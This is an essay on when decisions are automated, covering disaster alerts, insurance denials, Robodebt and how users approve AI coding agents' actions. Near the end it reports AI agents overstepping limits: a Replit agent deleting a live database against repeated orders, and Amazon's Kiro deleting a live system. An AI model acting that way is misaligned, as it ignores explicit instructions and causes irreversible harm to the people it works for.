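A train at 270 km/h that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 75 seconds and 2.8 kilometres to stop. With 12 seconds of warning, it is still travelling at about 227 km/h when the shaking begins. Automatic braking therefore often slows a train without stopping it in time.

In the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, a seismograph on Japan's Pacific coast gave 12 to 15 seconds of warning before dangerous tremors reached the area around Sendai (JR East, 2011). The system cut power to the high-speed line, and the emergency brakes came on about three seconds later (Government of Japan, *Lessons from Disasters*). Trains had slowed from about 270 to 100 km/h before the strongest tremors hit (Government of Japan, 2013). No high-speed train carrying passengers derailed, though an empty test train did.

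That earthquake began far offshore and was slow to reach full strength. In 2004, an earthquake close to the Joetsu line caused the first derailment of a high-speed train in service since the network opened in 1964, according to Nipponia's *Earthquake warning* (2005). A second train derailed in 2022. The Nation Thailand's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt* quotes an investigator who believed the train derailed just before or after it stopped. If so, faster braking would hardly have helped.

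JR East has nevertheless worked to shorten the delay between detection and braking. The news service Nordot reports that the delay fell from 3.9 to 1.3 seconds. A train at 320 km/h covers about 230 metres in those 2.6 seconds, so it can stop that much sooner. Placing sensors closer to the earthquake can save more time. According to The Japan Times (2017), seafloor sensors send the stop signal 10 to 30 seconds earlier.

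### ShakeAlert's thresholds and its false alarm

ShakeAlert, run by the US Geological Survey, provides earthquake warnings in California, Oregon and Washington. When a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Ridgecrest in July 2019, an app for Los Angeles sent no alert because the expected shaking there was below its threshold. Residents who had felt the shaking complained, and the city lowered the threshold. In December 2022, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake hit near Ferndale in northern California. State officials said about 3 million people received alerts, some around ten seconds before the shaking.

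On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to take cover (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). An official told KQED that the system had alerted too many people before, but had never sent an alert when there was no earthquake.

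USGS (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise. Requiring more stations to agree would filter out some errors, but waiting for one 20 kilometres further from the source would delay the alert by 3.3 seconds and widen the zone that gets no warning by 12 kilometres. An extra station would also help little if it shared the same faulty connection.

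A false alert usually frightens people and sends them under a table for a minute, and it briefly delays train passengers. This harm is small enough that acting without approval is reasonable. Evacuating a town is far more disruptive, but there is usually more time to decide.

### Valencia, October 2024

Floods killed about 230 people in the province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. Spain's weather agency had issued its highest rain warning at about 07:30, and the University of Valencia had cancelled classes the day before. But a province-wide warning of heavy rain does not show which streets will flood.

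The deadliest flood came down the Poyo ravine, a channel south-west of the city that is normally almost dry. Around midday, the river authority told the regional emergency centre that 264 cubic metres of water a second were flowing through it. The authority later reported that the flow was falling, down to about 29 cubic metres a second at 16:13. It sent no further message about the ravine until 18:43, when it reported 1,686. The authority's readings were available online, and the regional and national governments still dispute who should have been watching them.

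The regional emergency committee had met at 17:00, when towns further inland were already flooding. The regional emergencies minister had the authority to send an alert to every phone in the province. It went out at 20:11, about an hour and forty minutes after water began to flood the town of Paiporta. Of the 191 minutes between the start of the meeting and the alert, 103 passed before the river authority's message and 88 after it. The committee was also worried that a dam on another river might fail. The public record does not clearly show how much of the 88 minutes was spent deciding and how much was spent agreeing on the wording.

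The judge investigating the deaths has called the alert late and wrong. It told people to avoid travelling, but many victims were in garages or on ground floors and needed to go upstairs, which takes a minute or two. An instant alert at 18:43 would have come too late for some people in Paiporta but could have helped in towns that the water reached later.

### Altadena, January 2025

The Eaton fire started in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles, on the evening of 7 January 2025. It killed 19 people, 18 of them in the part of town west of Lake Avenue. The fire spread east at first, and wind grounded the aircraft that could have tracked it. The consultancy McChrystal Group reviewed the response for Los Angeles County, and most of the times below come from the county's extract from that review.

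| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:50 | Emergency callers report fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 00:55 | First confirmed building fire there |
| 02:18 | Firefighters report by radio that the fire is moving west |
| 03:00 | Commanders tell the county's emergency office to order evacuations |
| 03:25 | The office sends the first alerts covering the west |
| After 05:00 | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

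The first alerts went out 275 minutes after the first calls, and 208 of those minutes passed before the radio report that got the commanders' attention. The commanders then took 42 minutes to give the order, and the emergency office took another 25 to send the alerts. The decision accounts for 15 per cent of the delay. McChrystal Group found none of the addresses from the early calls in the records of damaged buildings, so the calls may have been weak evidence. Measured from the first confirmed building fire, the delay was 150 minutes, and more than half of it still came before the radio report.

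Responders saw the danger more than three hours before the first alert, when sheriff's deputies were going door to door and using loudspeakers to tell residents to leave. Around the same time, paramedics reported embers falling like snow and buildings on fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026), nobody passed their report to the fire's commanders because the paramedics were not assigned to the fire. Infobae's *Una investigación reveló las fallas de coordinación que agravaron los incendios* (2026) adds that the command had not formally included evacuations in its organisation, although some teams in the field assumed it had. Both articles draw on an inquiry by the Fire Safety Research Institute, commissioned by the governor and published in October 2026.

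The county fire department commissioned an earlier review from the consultancy Citygate, which concluded that "there was no failure" in ordering evacuations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026), Citygate held that commanders could not reasonably have acted sooner because they did not know the fire was moving west. The two inquiries disagree less about the commanders' reactions than about whether to judge the response by what the commanders knew or by what their organisation's staff knew. The commanders may have acted reasonably on the information they had, while their organisation failed to pass on what its own staff had seen.

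Accounts differ on whether commanders received an earlier warning. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that evacuation orders should cover all of Altadena's foothills, but commanders did not remember this. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) confirms a call at 23:23 and two text messages soon after, but the texts named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders.

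California's state auditor found further delays in December 2026. In one case, firefighters took more than 40 minutes to confirm the fire's location, and the alert went out more than an hour after they first learned of a possible threat. One zone in central Altadena never received its order because of what the county called a system issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026). California's attorney general is also investigating whether race, age or disability discrimination contributed to the delay.

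### Kerr County, July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, flash floods in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 130 people, including 27 girls and counsellors at Camp Mystic on the Guadalupe River in Kerr County. In the village of Hunt, the river rose 6.7 metres in about two hours before the gauge stopped working.

The forecast and the automatic alert came early. The National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, and at 01:14 it sent a flash flood warning to phones in the county. But most people were asleep, some had poor reception, and the girls at the camp had no phones with them. The county had no sirens along the river.

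The county's emergency coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep until about 05:30. The county judge, who heads the local government, was out of town. At 04:22, a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send the county's own phone alert to people in Hunt. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. According to news reports, the first messages went out an hour or more later. Some residents received theirs after 10:00.

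No one was monitoring this control loop. A duty officer who was awake at 01:14 would have had time to phone the camps, and people at Camp Mystic could have walked to higher ground in a few minutes. A siren triggered by upstream rain and river gauges would also have worked. Texas has since passed a law requiring sirens in flood-prone areas.

The table breaks down the delay in each of the three disasters, as far as public records allow. The delay is counted from the committee meeting in Valencia and from the first emergency calls in Altadena.

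| | Valencia | West Altadena | Kerr County |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable sign | 17:00 | 22:50 | 01:14 |
| Until the danger reached someone who acted on it | 1 hour 43 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Deciding or getting approval | 1 hour 28 minutes, including sending | 42 minutes | An hour or more, including sending |
| Sending the alert | – | 25 minutes | – |
| What people then had to do | Go upstairs | Drive out of the area | Walk uphill |

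The delays in the first row are better described as coordination time than detection time. In Altadena and Kerr County, somebody had already detected the danger, and the delay came from getting that information to someone who could use it.

### Getting the same picture to everyone

Emergency plans usually concentrate on communication, coordination and control. In *Crisis Management in Hindsight* (2007), the disaster researcher Louise Comfort argues that all three depend on cognition, by which she means the capacity to recognise a growing risk and act on it. In her main example, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, local, state and federal officials did not share an understanding of how serious the danger to New Orleans was. She recommends a common operating picture, a shared and constantly updated view of what is happening. The Fire Safety Research Institute found that responders to the Eaton fire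 lacked one.

Disaster response depends on organisation as well as equipment. In an earlier book, *Shared Risk* (1999), Comfort compared the responses to eleven earthquakes and found that responders adapted best where they had good means of sharing information and organisations flexible enough to use it. The earthquakes struck both rich and poor countries, and eleven cases are too few to cleanly separate the effect of information from that of wealth. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1988) noted that organisations also disagree about what coordination means. Some think it means telling others what they have decided, while others expect to decide together or to take orders from one agency.

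The number of connections grows quickly with the number of agencies. The institute interviewed people from 22 agencies for its inquiry into the Los Angeles fires (California Political Review, *No single failure caused LA fires, report finds. Who fixes the system?*, 2026). If each agency had to keep every other informed directly, they would have to maintain 231 connections. A shared map would reduce that to 22, but someone would still have to enter what the paramedics saw, and someone else would have to notice it among hundreds of other entries.

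Authority was also unclear. LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings* reports that McChrystal Group found the county's alert practices contradictory and officials confused about who could decide on evacuations. Settling who has that authority beforehand takes little effort and means a dispatcher doesn't have to look for a supervisor at four in the morning.

### After the alert

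Even an instant decision doesn't shorten the time people need to evacuate. Suppose a neighbourhood has 4,000 cars, the roads out can carry 1,200 an hour, and residents need 45 minutes to get ready. If the fire arrives three hours after the alert, 2,700 cars get out. Ordering the evacuation 42 minutes earlier gets 840 more out, while making the decision in one second instead of one minute gets about 20 more out. Opening the incoming lanes to outgoing traffic could double the roads' capacity and get everyone out without an earlier order.

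Real evacuations are less orderly. In Pacific Palisades, where a fire broke out earlier on the same day as the Eaton fire, drivers abandoned their cars in traffic, and a bulldozer later pushed the cars aside to let fire engines through. In Altadena, the sheriff's department had too few vehicles to cover every neighbourhood, and many older residents were not following alerts on their phones. Social media posts saying the fire was moving east made some people in the west reluctant to leave. Survivors told the institute they had not known whose information to trust. The Independent's *California announces investigation into delayed evacuation orders during LA-area wildfire* (2026) mentions a woman who had packed and left hours before her alert came.

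Deciding earlier can therefore save lives, but the useful gains are tens of minutes or hours. An experienced commander with good information can make the decision in a minute or two. Software could help more by collecting emergency calls, radio reports and satellite images for that commander.

### What a false warning costs

Officials hesitate partly because false warnings do harm. Two days after the Eaton fire began, a warning meant for people near a different fire went to phones across Los Angeles County, home to about 10 million people. *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*, from Fox 11 Los Angeles, reports that the error caused widespread confusion. In September 2023, the regional government of Madrid sent a phone alert telling people to stay at home because of a storm. The storm was milder in the city than forecast, and many residents mocked the alert.

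The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed people in the south-eastern United States and did not find that those in areas with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

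An evacuation can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose moving 10,000 people out for a night costs $300 each, or $3 million in total. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If a fire would kill ten of those people if they stayed, an evacuation order makes sense when the chance of the fire reaching them is above about 2.3 per cent. The threshold rises if evacuating is itself dangerous, or if a false order makes people ignore the next one. Even then, waiting more than 40 minutes to confirm a fire's location in a hurricane-force wind would be hard to justify.

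Officials can also send a milder message on weaker evidence. California uses evacuation warnings, which tell people to get ready, as well as evacuation orders. The Los Angeles Times reports that West Altadena never received a warning before its order. If officials had issued one at the time of the first emergency calls and the fire had stayed in the east, residents would have lost some sleep, but the warning would have given people who needed a ride, or help getting out of bed, four and a half more hours to find it.

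## When are volume and cost the real reasons for automating?

A fire commander makes a few dozen decisions in a night, but a bank, online platform or insurer may have to make millions in a day, which can overwhelm its staff even if each decision could wait a week. The earlier test was whether anyone would still automate the loop if competent people were present, cheap and not busy. Card payments in shops pass it because the customer is waiting at the till. Most moderation of online posts and most handling of security alerts fail it because the reason for automating them is volume. Insurance and benefit decisions fail it because the reason is mainly cost.

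### Staffing and queues

Suppose an office receives 12,000 cases a day and a person needs five minutes for each. That is 1,000 hours of work, or 125 eight-hour shifts. If the office opens every day and each employee works 220 shifts a year, it needs about 207 reviewers. If each reviewer costs $50,000 a year (an invented figure), the total is about $10 million a year, or $2.40 a case. With only 20 reviewers on duty, the office would fall behind by about 10,000 cases every day, even though each case still takes only five minutes.

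Five minutes per case is close to the targets that the insurer Cigna set its doctors in early 2022, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group. They had four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Some told a colleague that they could not do the job well in four minutes. If a case takes ten minutes instead of five, the office needs twice the staff.

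Delays build up even when there is enough staff on average, because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model of this, called M/M/1, has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and handling times that vary randomly around an average. The mean wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

wait = h · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where h is the average handling time and ρ is the load, meaning the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. If h is five minutes, the wait is 20 minutes at 80 per cent load, 95 minutes at 95 per cent, and more than eight hours at 99 per cent. Going from 80 to 95 per cent takes fewer than two extra cases an hour. A customer who waits 95 minutes for a five-minute decision may blame slow people, but for most of that time nobody was working on the case.

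Large teams have much shorter waits at the same load, because each case goes to whoever is free first. Ten reviewers sharing one queue at 95 per cent load keep the average wait to about 8 minutes. If the 12,000 cases arrive at random around the clock, the office needs at least 42 people on duty to keep up, and 44 would cut the average wait to little more than a minute. Keeping 44 on duty takes 132 shifts a day instead of the bare minimum of 125. Real offices need more staff than this, since cases tend to cluster in busy hours.

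### Payments, posts and alerts

The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Loop | Time available | Main reason for automating | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments in shops | A second or two | A waiting customer, and volume | Confirm a doubtful payment on their phone |
| Online posts | Minutes for a few, days for most | Volume | Set the rules and judge hard cases |
| Security alerts | About half an hour in an average criminal intrusion | Volume, mostly of false alarms | Investigate the most suspicious |
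| Insurance and benefit decisions | Days to months | Cost | Decide every refusal |

Visa's *Security at network scale* describes software that checks each card payment against more than 400 risk factors. The check takes about a millisecond, according to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, which relies on Visa's own account. Visa (2024) gives a rate of 65,000 transactions a second and a total of 160 billion, roughly a year's worth. Having people spend 30 seconds on each of those 160 billion transactions would take about 457,000 eight-hour shifts a day.

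Shoppers would not notice if a payment check took a tenth of a second instead of a millisecond, so a fast check mainly saves computing capacity. At 65,000 payments a second, about 65 one-millisecond checks are under way at any moment, compared with 65,000 if each check takes a second. Accuracy matters more to the bank, because a customer whose valid payment is declined may use a competitor's card instead. PaymentsJournal cites a study in which 51 per cent of cardholders in this situation used another card.

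Fraud checks have to be fast when a customer is waiting at the till, but they can take longer elsewhere. An online shop can hold a suspicious order for hours while an employee reviews it, because the goods have not left the warehouse. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a suspicious bank transfer by up to 72 extra hours. There are too many transfers for people to check them all in that time, but they can check the few that software flags.

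Online platforms have even more material to check. YouTube has said for years that users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Watching all of it once would take 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Most of it could wait for review, but a few videos do harm within minutes. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Over the next 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that its software blocked during upload.

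The Christchurch video needed only one decision, which a person could make in well under a minute. Software then had to apply it to every copy, and it missed some copies because people had edited them. Legal deadlines are longer. The European Union gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and the United States gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request. A moderator on duty could meet either deadline for a single post.

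Security analysts get many alarms, few of them real. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed analysts who complained that most alarms were false. Many came from rules that had correctly detected something unusual but legitimate. Suppose a company gets 2,000 alarms a day, of which four are real, and each takes ten minutes to check. Five analysts can check 240 a day, so if they pick alarms at random, each real one has a 12 per cent chance of being checked. Checking everything would take 42 analysts. Rewriting the worst rules would be cheaper. If that removed 1,500 false alarms, the same five analysts could check almost half of the remaining 500.

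### Bulk denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked each treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

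In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. It rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

Issuing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal by hand would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. His argument was about cost and applies whether or not the claims are urgent.

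Cigna had previously paid many small claims unchecked because, Muney said, reviewing them cost more than paying them. That is a good reason to skip the review, but it supports paying the claim as much as refusing it. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, four minutes of a doctor's time would cost only about $13. But former executives said processing a refusal the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, which would wipe out the saving. Whether Cigna could afford human review therefore depends on how thorough the review had to be.

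Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, checks claims after treatment, and refuses less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims. It said the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks and uses no artificial intelligence. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient. Cigna also says the savings go to employers and other clients. A spokesperson argues in the trade publication Becker's that automatic payment gives medical directors more time for complex reviews (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*).

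The two accounts' numbers are compatible. If 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6 per cent, PxDx checked about five million claims in two months. The dispute is about the refusals, since few people would object to the automatic payments. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, also from Becker's, reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews each refusal individually, in groups of up to 50. Cigna's published reply gives no duration for these reviews.

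Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal court let some of their claims proceed in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). Cigna's health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the court found that Cigna had abused its discretion by reading this as permission to use PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing. The case is still undecided, and in October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

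Appeals correct few wrong refusals. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices. The article reports that patients appealed about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, about 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected. The figures include refusals by people as well as by software.

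### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of welfare benefits, some of them paid five years earlier, so there was no hurry. The government had long compared the income people declared with their tax records, and officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employers. The overview of the official inquiry's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), puts the number of possible overpayments over three earlier years at 866,857. Investigating them all at the old pace would have taken 43 years. From September 2016, the government sent out 20,000 notices a week, enough to cover them all in 43 weeks.

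The new system was faster because it replaced the investigation with an average. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six months. If the employer reported the income as covering the whole year, the software assumed A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The person then appeared to have earned income while unemployed and to owe the government money.

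The law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not comply. Recipients could correct the figures online, but only about 40 per cent had made contact in the pilots. By late January 2017, Robodebt had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had processed. The letters omitted the compliance team's telephone number because the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

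Adding an officer to approve each notice would have achieved little, because an officer who saw only the average and had no time to phone an employer would have approved the same debt. A version run by staff in 2015 also used the tax data to raise debts when people didn't respond. The investigation, which took most of the time, protected people under the old system.

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people, that several suicides have been linked to it, and that total redress is about A$2.4 billion. Most of this is debts the government cancelled and refunded. It also includes A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's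 *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### What automation on cost can buy

Saving money is a legitimate reason to automate. A small town that cannot pay for night staff can still let people renew a parking permit at midnight. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* says that AI could cut some insurance tasks from 30–60 minutes to two or three. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas two reviewers may decide the same case differently, and one reviewer may decide it differently when tired.

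Automation can also shorten the wait for cases that people still review. Suppose software takes the easier half of the work from a reviewer at 95 per cent load, and the remaining cases take eight minutes each instead of five. The load falls to 76 per cent, and the average wait falls from 95 minutes to about 25.

These benefits depend on keeping enough reviewers. In January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, began a six-state trial of AI in approving certain treatments. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports long delays and backlogs. The group behind that report wants to end the trial. The report does not show whether a shortage of clinicians caused the delays, but the queue formula shows that a shortage could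 easily cause such delays.

Critics object that "people are too slow" often hides a decision about spending. *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* (Norman and Tahir) reports that executives of nearly every major American health insurer told analysts in 2026 that using AI for coverage decisions would help save money. The objection is strong when the spending would be modest. Cigna, which covered 18 million people, would have needed about 60 doctors to give each refusal four minutes. The objection is weak for card payments, because even a 30-second check of each payment would occupy hundreds of thousands of people to find a small number of frauds. An organisation that says its staff cannot keep up should say how many more people it would need, what they would cost, and who bears the consequences of mistakes if it doesn't hire them.

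### Spending attention where it counts

With thresholds, software decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. A review is worth its cost when

p · L > c

where p is the chance that the review corrects a mistake, L the loss from that mistake and c the cost of the review. If a review costs $2.40 and a wrong refusal costs the patient $350, it is worthwhile when p is above about 0.7 per cent. With a doctor at $13 a review, p must be above 3.7 per cent. But the patient bears the loss while the insurer pays for the review, so an insurer that counts only its own costs will review too little.

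One simple rule is to let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a person. If software could approve 94 per cent of the 12,000 daily cases, as Cigna says PxDx does, people would decide the other 720. At five minutes each, that would take 60 hours, or seven and a half eight-hour shifts, instead of the 125 shifts needed for people to decide every case. IBTimes UK reports that a Florida bill that would have required human review of all refusals passed the state's House but failed in its Senate.

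Triage means dealing first with the cases where attention does the most good. Before Robodebt, Australia's system did this by investigating the 20,000 most suspicious files a year. According to the inquiry, those files probably yielded most of the money that had actually been overpaid. Robodebt's extra volume therefore came from cases with less to recover and a higher risk of error.

Sampling means checking a random selection of the decisions that software makes alone. If the office checks 200 a day, which takes about two shifts, it will have checked 4,000 after 20 days. If 3 per cent of those are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent. A far smaller sample can reveal a serious fault. If one Robodebt notice in five had been wrong, investigating 50 at random would almost certainly have turned up several. Sampling doesn't help people whose cases aren't checked,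 so they still need a way to challenge decisions. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry's recommendations included a clear route to review, plain-language explanations, and publishing the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

In *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (Kennesaw State University, 2021), Bill Franks argues that people can approve every decision only when the number is manageable, and should otherwise monitor the whole process and be able to stop it. That is reasonable where a single mistake does little harm, as with offers on a website. It would not have been enough for Robodebt, because the government kept the scheme running even though the press was widely reporting wrong debts by early 2017.

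Human review also fails if reviewers have too little time to disagree with the software. A manager can test this by adding cases with known errors to the queue. If reviewers catch most of the errors when given four minutes per case but almost none when given ten seconds, the ten-second reviews aren't worth even their small cost.

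## Why do AI agents act without approval?

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can open files, run programs and send messages, and its user could approve each action first. Many users approve actions without reading the requests closely, or turn the requests off. A few agents have deadlines that no person could meet, but in office and software work, the only loss from waiting for approval is usually the user's time.

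Most of the evidence comes from programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the about one million agent actions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

### One task, five steps

Suppose a test of an online shop's checkout fails, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

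| Step | Possible harm | Can the developer undo it? | Cost of waiting an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The agent sees a password | No, but the password can be changed | A later finish |
| Run the test | The test deletes data | Usually | A later finish |
| Edit the code | The program breaks | Yes, from a saved version | A later finish |
| Send an error log to an outside service | Customers' data leaks | No | A later finish |
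| Change the live site | Customers cannot pay | Yes, but the shop loses sales | A later finish, or an hour's sales if the checkout is already down |

Waiting a minute for approval costs almost nothing unless the live checkout is down. If the shop takes £2,400 an hour, each minute of downtime costs £40 in lost sales. Even then, a developer on duty can read a one-line change in that minute, and a bad change could keep the checkout down for much longer.

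Agents have damaged live systems with deletions that could have waited an hour for someone to read the request. *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, describes two cases. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, had frozen all changes to his product and told an agent on the Replit platform 11 times not to make any, but it deleted his live database. At Amazon, an engineer asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting service. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region.

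The drawback of approval is that it interrupts the agent's work. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Giri and Raina (2026) describe in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* how Amazon's agent used to pause three times to fix one failing test: before running the tests, before editing the code and before running the tests again. If a longer task brings 30 requests and each takes 10 seconds, the user spends five minutes on them. But if the user leaves for an hour just before the first request, the agent waits for that hour.

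One reason Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives for reducing approval requests is that users could not start a large task and walk away. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says he doesn't want to sit and click "approve", and usually runs three or four sessions at once. He leaves them unattended because he would rather do something else, even though he is available and qualified to supervise them. He still reviews work that affects other teams himself. The users Giri and Raina quote likewise complain of lost momentum and tiredness, not missed deadlines.

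### How often people approve and interrupt

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), was 93 per cent. Giri and Raina found that users approved 97.1 per cent of requests in a week of Kiro sessions. Kiro asked before 15.8 per cent of its actions. Users had switched the requests off from the start in 13.4 per cent of Kiro sessions and 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions.

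Most requests are for safe, routine actions, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users can also be critical when they have something substantial to judge, as they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design rather than a danger the user spotted.

Experienced users approve less and interrupt more. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks this suggests that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary, but concedes that they may just set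 it harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17 per cent of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Most unattended runs are still short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and 0.8 per cent of those actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate human involvement, so 73 per cent is an upper limit.

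All these figures come from companies that sell agents and benefit when customers let the agents run longer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check through a university survey of 203 developers. It found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, by their own account. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent) than those who did not (43 per cent). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. They had suspected that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

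### Review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI.

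The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
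| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

Output reached 2.09 times its starting level. Other things changed at the company too, so the main estimate of AI's own contribution is only 1.46 times. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 39 received a written comment from a person and 61 did not. By the end, those 100 had become 310, of which about 65 received a comment and about 245 did not, so the number without any human comment had quadrupled.

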